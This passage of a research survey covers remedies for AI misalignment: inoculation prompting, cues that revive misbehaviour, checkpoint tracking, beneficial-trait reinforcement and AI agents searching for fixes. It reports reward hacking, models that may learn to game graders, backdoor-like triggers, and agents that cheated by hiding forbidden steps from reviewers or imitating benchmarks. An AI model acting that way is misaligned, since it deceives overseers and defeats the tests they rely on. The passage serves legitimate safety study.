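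Two experiments support the explanation. Tan and colleagues found that a prompt relying on an invented fact worked only after they had taught the model that fact. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training usually prevented more of it afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth case, none of the prompts made Qwen 2 cheat before training, yet they still worked as inoculations, so lack of surprise can't be the whole explanation there.

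Inoculation prompting has worked well in several settings. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including one in which the model only expressed odd tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data, such as writing insecure code. When Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen 2 entirely on cheating solutions, two of their four inoculation prompts left it better at writing correct programs than before training. Dubiński and colleagues report that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent in Anthropic's production environments.

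However, the developer has to know which behaviour to name, and small changes in wording matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery in a mathematics task, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt much less effective. Preliminary tests by Wichers and colleagues suggest that the protection may weaken with longer training. Inoculation also made two of six models more willing to misbehave on request.

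### When the behaviour comes back

Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation can tie misbehaviour to a cue instead of preventing it. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The trained model later gave misaligned answers under harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", while the original model did not.

In another test, training on a dataset led GPT-4.1 to call itself Hitler in 31 per cent of answers when a question included a certain formatting instruction. Adding "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training prompts nearly eliminated this behaviour in most of the models. Adding the same sentence to the test prompts brought the behaviour back in almost every answer, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought it back at substantial rates.

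Training a model on its own answers made the inoculation prompt less likely to trigger misaligned answers afterwards. After GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions, the exact prompt produced misaligned answers 11.6 per cent of the time if the model had written the training answers itself, and 21.6 per cent if another model had. In the first case, only the exact prompt still worked as a trigger. Including reasoning in the training answers may also help. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 18.4 per cent after training on ordinary answers, 6.3 per cent after training on a reasoning model's answers with the reasoning removed, and 3.1 per cent with the reasoning included, so most of the drop occurred even without the reasoning text.

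Reinforcement trains the model on its own answers and usually includes reasoning, which may explain Anthropic's better results. But Dubiński and colleagues did not test full reinforcement, and Anthropic measured its reduction without the inoculation prompt. Ordinary requests can resemble such a prompt, as when a programmer tells an agent that all that matters is passing the tests.

### Measuring traits at every checkpoint

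Developers can catch a spreading trait earlier by giving each checkpoint the same test questions. For example, a chart of word frequencies in the answers would have shown OpenAI's models mentioning goblins more often. Such a chart also shows when a trait began to spread, which narrows the search for the cause.

Developers need large samples to track rare traits. Telling a real rise from 1 to 2 per cent apart from chance takes a few thousand answers from each checkpoint. Tracking many traits also creates false alarms. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, each comparison will wrongly flag about five of every hundred traits that aren't changing.

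Choosing the questions is a more basic difficulty. The GPT-4o model trained partly on insecure code would have looked harmless on every chart if no one had thought to ask it for a Python string. Dubiński and colleagues doubt that developers can guess such cues without knowing what was wrong with the training data.

### Rewarding good conduct directly

Developers can reward good traits instead of suppressing bad ones one by one. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a June 2026 OpenAI study by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, tested whether good behaviour spreads as broadly as bad behaviour does in emergent misalignment.

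Researchers had a language model write difficult conversations in 12 fields, including medicine, law and engineering. The conversations covered 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. In one, a user preparing a blog post asks whether a medical trial that the assistant cited earlier is real. Each conversation had its own marking criteria, and the criteria for this one rewarded withdrawing the claim and inventing no new sources.

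These conversations made up 5 per cent of the reinforcement data, and OpenAI's standard mixture made up the rest. A baseline model started from the same point and used the same amount of computing, but trained only on the standard mixture. On new conversations, the model trained with these conversations had an average trait score of 0.607, compared with 0.406 for the baseline. It also did better on 44 of 53 separate benchmarks, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 benchmarks, and its scores were significantly worse on three.

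Improvements also carried over between fields. A model whose trait data excluded health and science still improved on health benchmarks. Another model, whose trait data covered only health, improved on 17 of 19 benchmarks unrelated to health. On programming tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, it scored 0.400 for not cheating, compared with 0.136 for the baseline.

Jagadeesh and colleagues then tried to undo the training by teaching models to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

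| Benchmark | Model before reinforcement | Model with beneficial-trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models got worse at medicine, but the second kept much more of its good behaviour elsewhere. But the comparison model had received no reinforcement, so any long run of reinforcement might have had the same effect. The evidence on hostile prompts is better because it comes from a comparison with the matched baseline. A prompt asking for misleading medical advice lowered the baseline's average score from 0.395 to 0.144, and the other model's from 0.455 to about 0.336.

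Nobody has directly compared OpenAI's "beneficial trait" training with Anthropic's approach, which relies more on a written constitution, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*.

### Would a model that pleases graders pass too?

Nearly all of these benchmarks have a grader, so a model that had learned only to work out what a grader rewards would also do well on them. It might still misbehave wherever it predicted that bad behaviour would score well, as Hacker-Opus did.

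Jagadeesh and colleagues trained two models on the same conversations, rewarding one for beneficial traits and the other for general helpfulness. The first improved significantly on seven of ten representative benchmarks, while the second showed no significant improvement. The reward therefore mattered, not just the conversations, but a model could learn from that reward either to be honest or to notice when graders value honesty.

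The paper also cites 16 benchmarks based on real user data, where the model is less likely to recognise a test. The model beat the baseline on 14 of them, but its average gain across the 16 was only 3.6 points, which implies about 11.5 on the other 37. We would expect this gap if the objection were right, but the two groups of benchmarks also measure different things.

In those tests, a monitor that read the model's reasoning and actions detected misbehaviour at least as well as it did in the baseline.

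The results are also harder to interpret because the new model refused 23.9 per cent of requests in the alignment tests, up from 13.2 per cent. When Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only cases in which neither model refused, scores rose on 19 of 20 tests, by 0.11 on average. Seven of those tests measured the trained traits, and excluding them reduces the average rise to about 0.06. Scores changed by −0.003 on deception in the chain of thought and by +0.002 on scheming, two of the tests most relevant to the objection.

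The study can't answer the objection because it never tests cases where the grader rewards behaviour the developer doesn't want. The contrastive method that Apollo Research and OpenAI used on o3 tests such cases, and could show whether the new model stays honest when the grader appears to reward dishonesty.

### Letting AI agents search for remedies

People designed all of these methods, but AI agents can also search for methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten failures, including flattery, deception and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods of any kind, tried each on a small model for about 30 minutes, and shared the results.

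Each failure had three to five benchmarks. The score for one benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method scores 0.8 on two benchmarks and 0 on a third, its arithmetic mean is 0.53 but its geometric mean is zero, so a method had to improve results on every benchmark. The evaluation also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

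For each of the ten failures, the best method also improved performance on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in most of the multi-turn conversations that another AI system used to provoke bad behaviour. Optimising for only one benchmark did not produce results that generalised.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures, allowing up to eight hours for each idea. On each failure, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. Chen and colleagues caution against comparing these results directly, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' score is the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and the scoring error had a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would be about eight points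 too high by chance.

Reward hacking can also occur in the search. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 agent runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, some built training data to imitate the benchmark, and some hid forbidden steps from the reviewer. The approach also needs good benchmarks for the failure, so it doesn't help with failures nobody knows how to measure.

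### What developers have tested at full scale

The evidence from production-scale training is strongest for preventing cheating and for inoculation prompting. Anthropic has begun using inoculation prompting when training Claude. OpenAI tested rewards for beneficial traits in a realistic reinforcement run, and tested confessions on a version of GPT-5 Thinking.

| Remedy | Largest test described here |
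|---|---|
| Preventing cheating; inoculation prompting | Anthropic's production environments |
| Rewarding beneficial traits | An OpenAI model trained mostly on standard reinforcement data |
| Measuring traits at checkpoints | Four checkpoints of o3, examined after the run |
| Automated search | An early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8; mainly models with 2 to 7 billion parameters |
| Influencing motives through documents | Large Anthropic models, in a simple training environment |
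| Trusted directions | One model with 3 billion parameters |
| Subtracting a trait penalty | Proposed by Soubki and colleagues, without a test |

In the Opus 4.8 test, agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 training examples to bring the early checkpoint close to the released model's alignment scores. Chen and colleagues measured only the ten failures the agents were trying to fix, and they caution that the result does not extend to alignment as a whole.
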